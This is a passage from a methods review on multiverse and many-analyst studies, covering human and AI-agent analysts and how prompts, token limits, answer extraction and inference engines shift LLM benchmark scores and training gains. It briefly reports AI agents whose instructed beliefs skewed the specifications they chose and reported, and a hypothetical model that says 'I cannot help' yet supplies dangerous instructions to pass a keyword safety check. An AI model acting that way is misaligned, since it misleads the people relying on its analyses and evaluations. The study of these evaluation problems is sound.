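In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 men from the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and included the number of matches and cards for each pair of player and referee. Two raters had graded the players' skin tone from photographs.

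The teams' results are odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median, 1.31, means that the odds of a red card are 31 percent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, though all except three were no higher than 1.48. The highest estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

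The 29 teams used 21 different sets of control variables and several types of regression. They reviewed each other's methods before seeing each other's results, and could change their analyses afterwards, but they still did not agree. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the quality ratings they gave each other readily explained the differences.

One team's leader noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might explain several of the non-significant results. Some analysts thought these controls indefensible because the data recorded where each man was playing in 2014, whereas his red cards came from his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used the controls to repeat their analysis without them, and let each team choose which version to keep. Only four of the 29 final analyses controlled for club. A multiverse analysis would typically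 include that control in a third or a half of its specifications, so the two methods can differ greatly in how often they include the same choice.

Later studies were larger. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) lists the 2020 study among those in which teams reached conflicting conclusions.

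In 2022 Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) points out that the teams disagreed even about the sign of the effect. Borjas and Breznau later compared 42 teams by their views on immigration. Opponents of immigration tended to find that it reduces support for welfare, and supporters tended to find the opposite. The two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by an average of 2.8 points for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population.

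### The same experiment with AI agents

Many-analyst studies take a lot of labor. Gao and Xiao cite one in finance that took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years. AI agents, language models that write and run code by themselves, can do a similar job for a few dollars per analysis. Three studies from 2026 tried this. Bertran and colleagues reused the red-card data and added two other datasets. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, focused on immigration and welfare, and Gao and Xiao used ten years of trading records for a large American share fund.

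| Question for the agents | Size | Spread of answers | Choices that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards; AI help and programmers' speed; television news and political consistency | 4,946 runs, of which 3,303 passed an automated audit | Estimates on both sides of zero for television news | For television news: controls, type of regression, standard errors, pooling of survey years |
| Immigration and support for welfare | 60 runs, about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed quality control and review | 71 percent of estimates negative | Measure of immigration, handling of differences between countries |
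| Six trends in the fund's trading | 150 agents | Middle half of the estimates 0.43 to 10.69 percentage points wide, depending on the trend | Dollars or shares, logarithms or raw values, type of measure |

A single choice sometimes accounted for almost all the disagreement. When Gao and Xiao's agents estimated the trend in trading volume, those who measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1 percent a year, and those who counted shares found a decline of 4.6 percent. This choice explained 95 percent of the variance between agents. In the immigration study, the main choice was between the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving. Analyses of the number living there were much more likely to give a negative effect, and analyses of arrivals tended to give a positive one.

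The agents' instructions also affected their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents different personas, from a sceptic who expected the hypothesis to be false to an analyst told to find the strongest possible support for it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two personas, depending on the dataset. A second model audited each run and rejected far more of the runs by support-seeking agents, which reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

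Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough for agents to reproduce 72 percent of the gap between human opponents and supporters of immigration, even when the agents had instructions to analyse the data rigorously. This result may differ from Bertran's because of the procedure. Each of Miao's agents fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap further.

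AI agents may still miss choices that people would make. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, while 58 percent of the human teams in the finance study had calculated relative changes. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they called for an average change per year. The agents' choices also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents on one model chose the same statistic, while the agents on another model from the same company all chose a different one.

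Agreement between agents doesn't prove that a method is good either. Written peer review barely changed the spread in their results. When the agents then read the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 percent among those that moved to the same kind of measure, but they seem to have been copying. When measuring trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

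### Different questions and faulty analyses

A wide spread means little if the analysts were answering different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl made this argument about the red-card study in 2021, after reading the teams' reports. They identified at least four interpretations of the question:

- Some teams wanted to know whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, for whatever reason. This calls for a simple comparison with no controls.
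- Most were looking for discrimination, and so tried to hold constant any other reason for a red card, such as playing in defence.
- Some looked for the variables that best predict red cards and checked whether skin tone was one of them.
- Others tried unusual methods in order to widen the range of findings.

Each interpretation has its own estimand, the exact quantity the analyst wants to estimate, and the right controls depend on that estimand. The number of goals a player has scored may help predict red cards, but a study of discrimination should not control for it, because a red card reduces the time a player has to score.

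Auspurg and Brüderl then chose the question about discrimination and ran their own multiverse. They varied the treatment of age, height, weight, position, club or country, and victories, which gave 486 regressions. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. Every estimate was above 1, and 68 percent were significant.

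That comparison exaggerates the effect of a clear question, because a good part of the original spread came from two outliers, the teams that reported 2.88 and 2.93. Without them, the standard deviation of the original estimates falls to about 0.18. It was 0.10 among the ten teams that had clearly been studying discrimination, so a shared question still seems to reduce disagreement.

Unclear questions explain only part of the disagreement, because results also varied in the AI studies when the organisers fixed the estimand in advance. Bertran and colleagues fixed it for all three datasets, and the estimates for television news still fell on both sides of zero. When Miao and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with a fixed measure of immigration and a fixed outcome, agents with opposing beliefs still disagreed about as much as before.

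Some analyses may be wrong, and it is unreasonable to count those as evidence of uncertainty. But reviewers don't always agree on which ones are wrong. Miao and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics check each of 40 AI analyses for major errors. At least two of the three approved 31 of the analyses, but agreement among the reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing faulty analyses from a multiverse is therefore another choice that others might make differently.

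A narrow spread can be misleading too. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that their result would lose significance if they had missed a factor correlated at just 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards. They thought it fairly likely that such factors exist, such as the exact minutes each man played. All 486 regressions lacked that information, so comparing them could not reveal the problem. Similarly, if the test questions were in a model's training data, its gain may look robust under every template and extractor.

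### Which choices are equivalent

Researchers usually justify a multiverse by calling its options arbitrary or equally reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that there is little guidance on how to tell whether that is true. If some options are much worse than others, the poor analyses can hide a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad distinguish three ways in which two options may not be equivalent: one may be a worse measure of the concept, the two may estimate different effects, or one may give a less precise estimate.

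Del Giudice and Gangestad distinguish three types of decision. In a Type E decision, the researcher has good reason to think the options are equivalent, so a multiverse can include them all. In a Type N decision, the researcher has good reason to think the options are not equivalent, so mixing them would be a mistake. In a Type U decision, it is uncertain whether the options are equivalent. For Type U decisions, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend a deliberately exploratory analysis, which maps how the results vary without treating the whole set as a test of one claim.

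Two paraphrased prompt templates are plausibly a Type E decision. Suppose one begins "Answer the following question" and the other "Please answer the question below", and everything else is identical. Both set the same task, the harness scores responses the same way, and neither should give a noisier score. If a training gain is 10 points with one and 2 with the other, the objection from unclear questions doesn't apply. The developer can't dismiss the second figure as the answer to a different question, so the difference is a weakness in the claim. This reasoning wouldn't hold if one template also asked for a boxed answer, as one of Lyu's did.

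Choosing between a keyword check and a harm rubric is a Type N decision. A keyword check counts a response as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot help". A harm rubric tells a judge to decide whether the response gives real help with something dangerous. A response that says "I cannot help" and then provides the dangerous instructions passes the keyword check but fails the rubric. If the response ignores the request and talks about the weather, it fails the keyword check even though the rubric counts it as safe.

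Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. Before training, 40 responses contain a refusal phrase and 50 are harmless according to the rubric. After training, the figures are 80 and 60. The gain is 40 points by the keyword check and 10 by the rubric. Both can be correct, because the model has learned to use refusal phrases more than it has learned to withhold help. The average gain of 25 points describes neither change, and the 30-point difference is not uncertainty about a single gain. The objection is right in this case, and the evaluator should analyse the two measures separately.

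The choice between two judge models that apply the same rubric is often a Type U decision. Both are supposed to measure the same thing, but one may grade more strictly or give more credit for an apology. An evaluator can sometimes determine whether they are equivalent by comparing both with careful human ratings. Until then, reporting the results for each judge is safer than assuming they are interchangeable.

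In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman accept that these distinctions may be sensible in theory but doubt that they will settle many disputes. Classifying a decision requires knowledge of the subject and of statistics, and they expect uncertain cases to be common. Without preregistration, researchers could also declare options equivalent or not depending on which results they prefer.

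Gao and Xiao's second experiment supports the point about uncertain cases. They built a system of AI agents to run multiverse analyses of ten published papers. One agent listed the options, and another rated them before anyone had calculated an estimate. Of 1,857 options, the second agent rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624, about a third, questionable. The system kept the questionable options but flagged them.

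In three of the ten papers, the agent rated the original researchers' main choice invalid. Rating the options in advance prevents the results from influencing the list, but the ratings can still be wrong, and the original researchers might well disagree with them.

### What the set of results can be used for

Whether a mixed set of analyses is a problem depends on its purpose. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish criticism, persuasion and inference. A critic only needs to show that the researchers could plausibly have made different choices and got a different answer. A critic can reasonably include analyses with different estimands, because a vague claim lets its maker pick whichever interpretation works best. If a developer says only that training made a model "safer", a critic can fairly point out that the gain is 40 points by one measure and 10 by another.

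Researchers can also use a multiverse to persuade readers that a conclusion is solid. Rohrer did this in a 2017 study of birth order, where the vast majority of specifications showed no significant effect on almost all the personality traits. This approach works only if the results agree and readers accept the list of specifications. Orben and Przybylski's study of teenagers and screens did not convince Twenge and colleagues, who analysed the same surveys with a different set of specifications and found a substantial negative association between social media and girls' well-being.

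The most demanding purpose of a multiverse is inference, which means working out what is true. The analyses must all have the same estimand, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them. Rohrer and colleagues think a multiverse is a valuable reminder that any analysis could have been different, but they warn against taking it too seriously as a way to resolve uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues are more optimistic, and treat the specifications as a distribution. Their *m*-value measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. For a reported result *t* it is

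*m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)*

If a developer reports a gain of 12 points, and only 20 of 1,000 reasonable specifications give 12 or more, *m* is 0.04. A *p*-value would not show this, because it is calculated from the chosen specification alone. Miao and colleagues compared 897 results from the human immigration teams with their 4,392 AI specifications. If the human results had been typical draws from that set, 5 percent would have had an *m*-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5 percent did, as did 40 percent of the statistically significant results.

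They interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Another possibility is that people use methods that the agents seldom try. About 20 percent of the human specifications used a type of model that did not appear in the AI set, and Gao and Xiao's agents also explored a narrower range than human teams. Human results could then fall in the tails without any selection, so the reliability of an *m*-value depends on the set of specifications behind it.

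The same problem affects any average over specifications. Rohrer and colleagues describe an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the results that appear most often are the most likely to be true. How often a result appears also depends on how many similar options the researcher listed. For example, Lyu's two gains on ARC-Challenge are 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 with the lenient one. If paraphrasing the template does not change these gains, ten templates with the box-only extractor and one with the lenient extractor give an average gain of 28.7 points. One template with the box-only extractor and ten with the lenient extractor give an average of 11.7, although the models behave the same way in both cases.

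Rohrer and colleagues discuss the alternative of treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however rarely it appears. In Lyu's case, the evaluator would report both gains. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it gives a single odd specification as much influence as Leamer's extreme bounds did, so the choice of which specifications to include matters a great deal.

Averaging makes most sense when the options are equivalent and resemble a sample from a larger population, as paraphrased templates do. Users will word their requests in countless ways, and an average over many wordings estimates the gain they will typically see. Extractors and harm rubrics have no comparable population, so an average over them usually has no obvious meaning. Rohrer and colleagues think multiverse analysis ultimately points towards a multilevel model. For a training gain, such a model could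 estimate the average over templates separately for each scoring rule, and how much the gain varies between templates.

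## Experiments that change prompts, token limits and answer extraction

Researchers can measure the effect of an evaluation setting by holding a model fixed and changing only that setting. Most of these experiments include several models, so they can also reveal interactions, in which a setting affects some models more than others and so changes the measured gain from training.

### Prompt wording and layout

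In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that small changes in prompt formatting, such as different capitals, spaces or separators, could change a model's score considerably. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues compared paraphrases of the same instructions and found significant differences in accuracy. Like most early work, these papers focused on one feature of the prompt at a time, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

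In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five features of multiple-choice prompts together: the option labels (6 versions), the separators between options (7), the order of the options (6), the instruction wording (13), and whether the prompt includes worked examples (2). Combining these gives 6,552 versions of every question. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected about 250 million responses from small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

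Arbitrary choices moved scores by more than 10 points and changed the ranking of the models. Averaged over the other choices, instruction wording alone changed a Mistral model's score by 8 points. The best prompt also varied by model. One model did best when Greek numerals labelled the options, while the Mistral model did better with two other styles. Adding worked examples reduced the variation but still left a wide range of scores.

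The most dramatic result in *DOVE* is that one model scored anywhere from 1 to 99 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short text continues. This range needs careful interpretation because one of the six option orders always puts the correct answer first. A model that always picks the first option would score 100 percent with that order, regardless of its ability, and no evaluator would use that order in an ordinary test. Each score also comes from only 100 questions, so its standard error can be as large as 5 points.

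Habba and colleagues crossed every prompt option with every other, so their data come close to a full multiverse of prompts and can show how features combine. The data can't show why a score changes, because the study scored every response with one method, which matched it to the answer choice closest in meaning. A low score could therefore reflect wrong answers, or right answers in a form that the method matched incorrectly.

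In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation by running 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On five of the benchmarks, they scored the models both with a conventional automatic method and with a judge that was given the correct answer. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge.

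They also used rank correlation to measure how closely the models' ranking under one template matched their ranking under another. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
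| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring rather than the models. The MATH row supports this conclusion, since the conventional scoring program for that benchmark already recognises different forms of the same expression and a judge adds almost nothing. GPQA-Diamond fits less well, because the ranking of the four models still changes a good deal across prompts when a judge scores the answers.

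The multiple-choice comparisons (the first three rows) also change both how models answer and how their answers are marked. The conventional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, whereas the judge marks a written response. The greater stability may therefore come from letting models answer in their own words, and not only from more flexible marking.

People then marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73 percent of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, this was true of only 52 percent, so for nearly half of those questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. These differences mostly cancel out in an average score, so the score can stay stable even when answers to individual questions change.

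Stronger models are still sensitive to some changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the drop in points for the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
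| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lower scores most consistently, but they test how models cope with careless users, and an evaluator choosing a template would not add any. Padding the prompt with extra spaces, newlines or quotation marks is much closer to a choice evaluators make without noticing. It lowers GPT-5's score by less than a point and the small Llama model's by more than 21 points. Paraphrases hardly matter except for GPT-5, but a language model wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that such rewording may make questions easier.

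A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. That figure counts any swap, even between models with almost equal scores. The rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9 for extra spaces around punctuation or split words, and about 0.65 for padding with quotation marks or newlines.

By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that changing the prompt did not significantly affect any model's score. Eight models answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, or with a required answer format. A further test showed that any difference was negligible for the strongest models, but it could not rule out a meaningful effect for the small ones. The strongest models scored 97 to 99 percent, which leaves little room for a prompt to help.

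The order of worked examples in a prompt can also change accuracy. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent and was lowest when the examples were in their original dataset order.

In one set of experiments, the template determined whether a method improved a model's score. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, studied models that start from a blank response and fill in tokens in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Filling in several tokens at a time is faster but may reduce accuracy. On MATH-500, one fast method lowered a model's score by 3.8 points under one template (from 37.6 to 33.8) and raised it by 1.2 points under another (from 34.0 to 35.2). The 1.2-point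 gain amounts to only six questions out of 500, but the ranking of other methods in the study also changed between templates. The scores of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, varied much less.

### Token limits

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and changed nothing except the token limit.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Responses that reached the limit |
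|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

An eight-token limit is unrealistic for evaluating mathematics, so the first row mainly shows how extreme the effect can get. The 256-token limit is more worrying because a score of 51.55 percent is believable for a mediocre model. Setting the limit too high does little harm by comparison. In a second series of runs, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven of the 1,319 answers and lengthened the average response from 290 tokens to 293.

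Reasoning modes need a much higher token limit. When Verma switched on the same model's reasoning mode, called thinking mode, and kept the limit at 256 tokens, every response ran out of tokens during the reasoning and gave no final answer. Accuracy was 8.4 percent.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested the same model on the same problems with thinking off and a limit of 256 tokens. The model scored 87.5 percent, compared with Verma's 51.55 percent. Its responses averaged about 150 tokens, while Verma's averaged 290 when the limit was high enough for them to finish. Most of the gap probably comes from a prompt that led to shorter answers. A limit that is adequate with one prompt template can therefore be too low with another.

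In these experiments, the model scored 56.9 percent with thinking mode on and 93.1 percent with it off at a limit of 512 tokens. Thinking mode only caught up at 2,048. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model, scored only 18.4 percent in thinking mode at 512 tokens, because its reasoning was longer and almost never finished. Someone who compared the two models with these settings would conclude that the smaller one was much better at arithmetic.

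The leading model can change with the token limit, even when all the limits look reasonable. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models at seven limits. On GSM8K with 256 tokens, Llama-3.3 70B scored 62.4 percent and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6 percent. GPT-OSS was ahead at 512 tokens, though not significantly, and had a clear lead at 1,024 and above. On 3 to 19 percent of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, a model answered correctly at a lower limit but incorrectly at a higher one, even when the analysis excluded responses that had hit the limit.

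Published benchmarks sometimes contain limits that current models cannot work with. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark allows five tokens per answer, but the service used to run GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16. Every request failed. The harness then searched the error messages for answer letters, which gave the model a score of 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4 percent. Another benchmark cuts off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while still reasoning, so its answers were empty. Correcting this raised its score by 85.9 points.

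Errors caused by token limits or answer extraction are easy to detect once someone looks at the responses. *CleanScore* (2026) preregistered a limit of 320 tokens and found that it depressed the GSM8K scores of two Qwen models. It reran both models with a limit of 768 tokens, which no response reached, and an extractor that also accepts boxed answers. It reports the new results next to the preregistered ones.

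### How a token limit creates a false gain

A token limit distorts a training gain when training changes the length of the responses. Nie and colleagues split a score into two parts, which in words gives

*score = F × (accuracy of finished responses) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of truncated responses)*

where *F* is the share of responses that finish. In their run with 512 tokens and thinking on, 37.4 percent of the responses finished and 99.0 percent of those were right. Of the truncated ones, 31.8 percent were right. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9, the observed score.

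Suppose a training step makes a model more concise and changes nothing else. Both before and after training, the model is right in 90 percent of the responses it finishes, and the harness marks every truncated response wrong.

| | Responses finished | Accuracy when finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 90% | 54.0 |
| Trained model | 95% | 90% | 85.5 |

The measured gain is 31.5 points. If truncation is unrelated to difficulty, both models would also have been right in 90 percent of the responses that were cut off. With a token limit high enough for every response to finish, each would score 90 and the gain would be zero. If training had instead made responses longer, so that the two rows were swapped, the measured result would be a loss of 31.5 points, even though the model was just as good at mathematics.

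The assumption about difficulty matters because harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Suppose that with a higher token limit each model would solve only half of the problems it did not finish. The base model's score would then rise by 20 points to 74, and the trained model's by 2.5 points to 88. The real gain would be 14 points, and truncation would account for the other 17.5. The figures in the table are the same under either assumption, so they are not enough to determine how much of the gain is real. An evaluator could find out by running both models again with a higher limit.

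Leaving out truncated responses does not solve the problem. Accuracy among finished responses is 90 percent for both models, so this method always gives a gain of zero, even when the real gain is 14 points, because the trained model gets no credit for finishing harder problems. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared models only on the questions that all of them finished. On MATH-500 with 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led on the full set with about 71 percent, while Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four models finished. This comparison is fairer because the models are scored on the same questions, but those are likely to be the easier ones. A company that has to cap response length may care more about the full set.

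Whether the other assumption holds, that truncated responses score nothing, depends on the extractor. In Verma's run at 256 tokens, only 40.8 percent of the responses finished, but the score was 51.55 percent. Even if every finished response was right, at least 18 percent of the truncated ones must have received credit. Nie and colleagues' extractor takes the last number in the text when it finds no marked answer, so unfinished reasoning can count as correct.

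*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a real case with similar numbers. The researchers trained Qwen-4B to reason more briefly. The original model averaged 62.4 percent across several benchmarks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and two trained versions averaged 61.0 and 62.3 percent with responses of about 2,000 tokens. Training therefore saved tokens and slightly lowered accuracy. When the original model was limited to 2,048 tokens, it hit the limit in 93.3 percent of its responses and scored 31.9 percent. Against that baseline, the trained versions appear 29 and 30 points better.

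The comparison is reasonable for its purpose of showing that training a model to be brief works better than cutting it off, but it would be badly misleading as evidence of a gain in mathematical ability. The trained versions' average length suggests that a strict limit of 2,048 tokens would have truncated some of their responses, so the gap would probably be smaller if both sides had the same limit.

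### Answer extraction and the scoring path

Answer extraction is the easiest setting to study in isolation, because a researcher can store the responses and score them again. Verma did this with one set of GSM8K responses from Qwen3-8B. A rule that took the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37 percent. A second rule, which accepted only a number after a particular marker, gave 87.87 percent. A third looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign near the end, and gave 54.59 percent because it often picked up an intermediate step of the calculation. The third rule was the loosest, so lenient extractors do not always raise the score.

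*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found the same dependence in models that reason at length. Different extraction rules gave different answers from the same response, and some found none. The paper replaced the rules with an extra step in which a model generates the final answer again. This method agreed better with human marking.

Extraction failures affect some models far more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-based extractor found no answer in 47.4 percent of Llama-3 3B's responses to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but in only 1.3 percent of Gemma-3 27B's. The larger model sometimes has the higher failure rate, as on GPQA, where the extractor failed on 21.2 percent of responses from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and 4.9 percent from the 8-billion-parameter one. When failure rates differ this much, comparing the models' scores partly measures differences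 in formatting, as it did for Lyu's two models.

Berriche and colleagues found that one cybersecurity model scored 0.3 percent when its response had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0 percent when only the beginning had to match. How unreadable responses are scored can have an even larger effect. On a test with 1,000 questions, the extractor could read only two of Gemma-4's answers, and both were right. The benchmark's own rule divides correct answers by readable ones, which gives a score of 100 percent, whereas dividing by all the questions gives 0.2 percent.

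These are the worst cases; among the eight models whose scores depended on the extractor, the median difference was 1.3 points. Most models answer in a form that any sensible extractor can read, but a few fail almost completely. The choice of extractor can therefore still have a large effect on the comparison between a particular pair of models, and someone has to inspect their responses.

Researchers using multiple-choice tests must also choose whether to score the answer a model generates or the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. Verma scored a model recorded as Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. A chat template is the standard formatting that marks which text comes from the user and where the model's turn begins.

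| Scoring path | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated answer, chat template, no worked examples | 77.20% |
| Generated answer, chat template, five worked examples | 75.20% |
| Letter probabilities, plain prompt, five worked examples | 75.80% |
| Letter probabilities at the first position, chat template | 21.10% |

Random guessing would score about 25 percent. The last path uses the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position of the response, but a model in chat format may begin with something other than a letter. Those probabilities are then weak evidence of which option it would choose, which explains Verma's 56-point gap between generated answers and letter probabilities.

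A multiverse analysis should leave out the fourth path because it is clearly a worse measure than the others. The three compatible paths differ by only 2 points, but even that could determine which of two close models scores higher.

Other disagreements between scoring methods are harder to dismiss. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent with generated answers and 86.6 percent with probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 and 59.2 percent. Qwen3.6 is therefore 40.2 points ahead by the first method and 27.4 points behind by the second. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method better in general, though a fixed extraction pattern may partly explain Gemma-4's low score on generated answers. The median difference between the methods was 2.8 points, so here too a typical model's score changes little.

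### Inference engines

An inference engine is software that loads a model's weights and runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines and a reference library. They kept the weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware the same and set the temperature to zero. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with the reference library and with Ollama, the engine that differed most.

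| Model | Reference | Ollama | Spread across all six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.8% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.1 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | 16.6 points |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.4 points |

Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain most of the large gaps. Ollama adds a start-of-text marker even when the prompt already has one. Removing the extra marker raised accuracy by 8.3 points for the Llama model and 7.4 for the DeepSeek model, and Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template does not use that marker. Ollama also penalizes words the model has already used, which hurts accuracy in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers. Switching off the penalty added 11.7 points for the DeepSeek model, which reasons at length, and 1.7 for Llama. Training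 a model to write out long reasoning could therefore look less successful on an engine that applies this penalty by default.

Smaller differences remain when the defaults match. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of a token's probability. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs, and therefore the rest of the response. Pape and colleagues found that individual optimizations with this effect could change a GPQA-Diamond score by up to 3.5 points, or seven of its 198 questions, in no consistent direction.

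The text of a model's answers changes much more often than the marks they receive. Verma kept the same engine and switched only the code that computes attention. This changed the text on 55 percent of 256 GSM8K prompts, while rerunning the same configuration changed it on less than 1 percent. Accuracy went from 90.2 to 92.6 percent, a difference of six questions.

The ranking of the models was also fairly stable. It matched the ranking from the reference library in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark that Pape and colleagues tested. In the other, two models only 2.5 points apart on GPQA-Diamond switched places. Engine effects are therefore most likely to matter when gains are small, or when the scores before and after training come from different engines. A change of engine is hard to spot in published work. Of 2,257 conference papers that ran language models locally and released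 no code, only 36 percent named the engine.

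## Re-scoring models before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can test a training gain directly by re-scoring the base model and the trained model under other settings. Studies that do this mostly cover reinforcement learning in small open models, because outsiders need the weights from before and after training. All the gains they examine are in capabilities, mainly mathematics and general knowledge.

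### Separating format from answers

The question about Anna's running speed comes from Lyu's study, the most detailed of these. Lyu asked whether reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a model's answers in other subjects or only changes where in the response it writes them. The main experiment used seven pairs of released models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model directly from the first by reinforcement learning. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, under two prompt templates. Lyu then ran the stored responses through answer extractors copied from six public code repositories.

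Lyu also wrote a new extractor, the fixed extractor, to treat both models alike. It looks for an option letter in a box, then after "the answer is" or "Answer:", then on a line of its own, and finally after "option" or "choice". A response with none of these counts as wrong. The two readings give

*format gain = gain with the public extractor − gain with the fixed extractor*

*format share = format gain / gain with the public extractor*

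For the pair that answered Anna's question, the gains on ARC-Challenge were 30.6 and 9.8 points, so the format gain was 20.8 points and the format share was 68 percent.

Each comparison covered one pair of models, one benchmark, one template and one public extractor. Because a format share is meaningful only when there is a gain to divide, Lyu kept a comparison only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the reported gain began at 2 points or higher. The fixed extractor also had to find an answer in at least half of each model's responses, and its rates for the two models could differ by no more than 20 points. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge), 46 comparisons met both conditions. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. The format share was 82 percent, with a confidence interval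 from 77.4 to 87.2.

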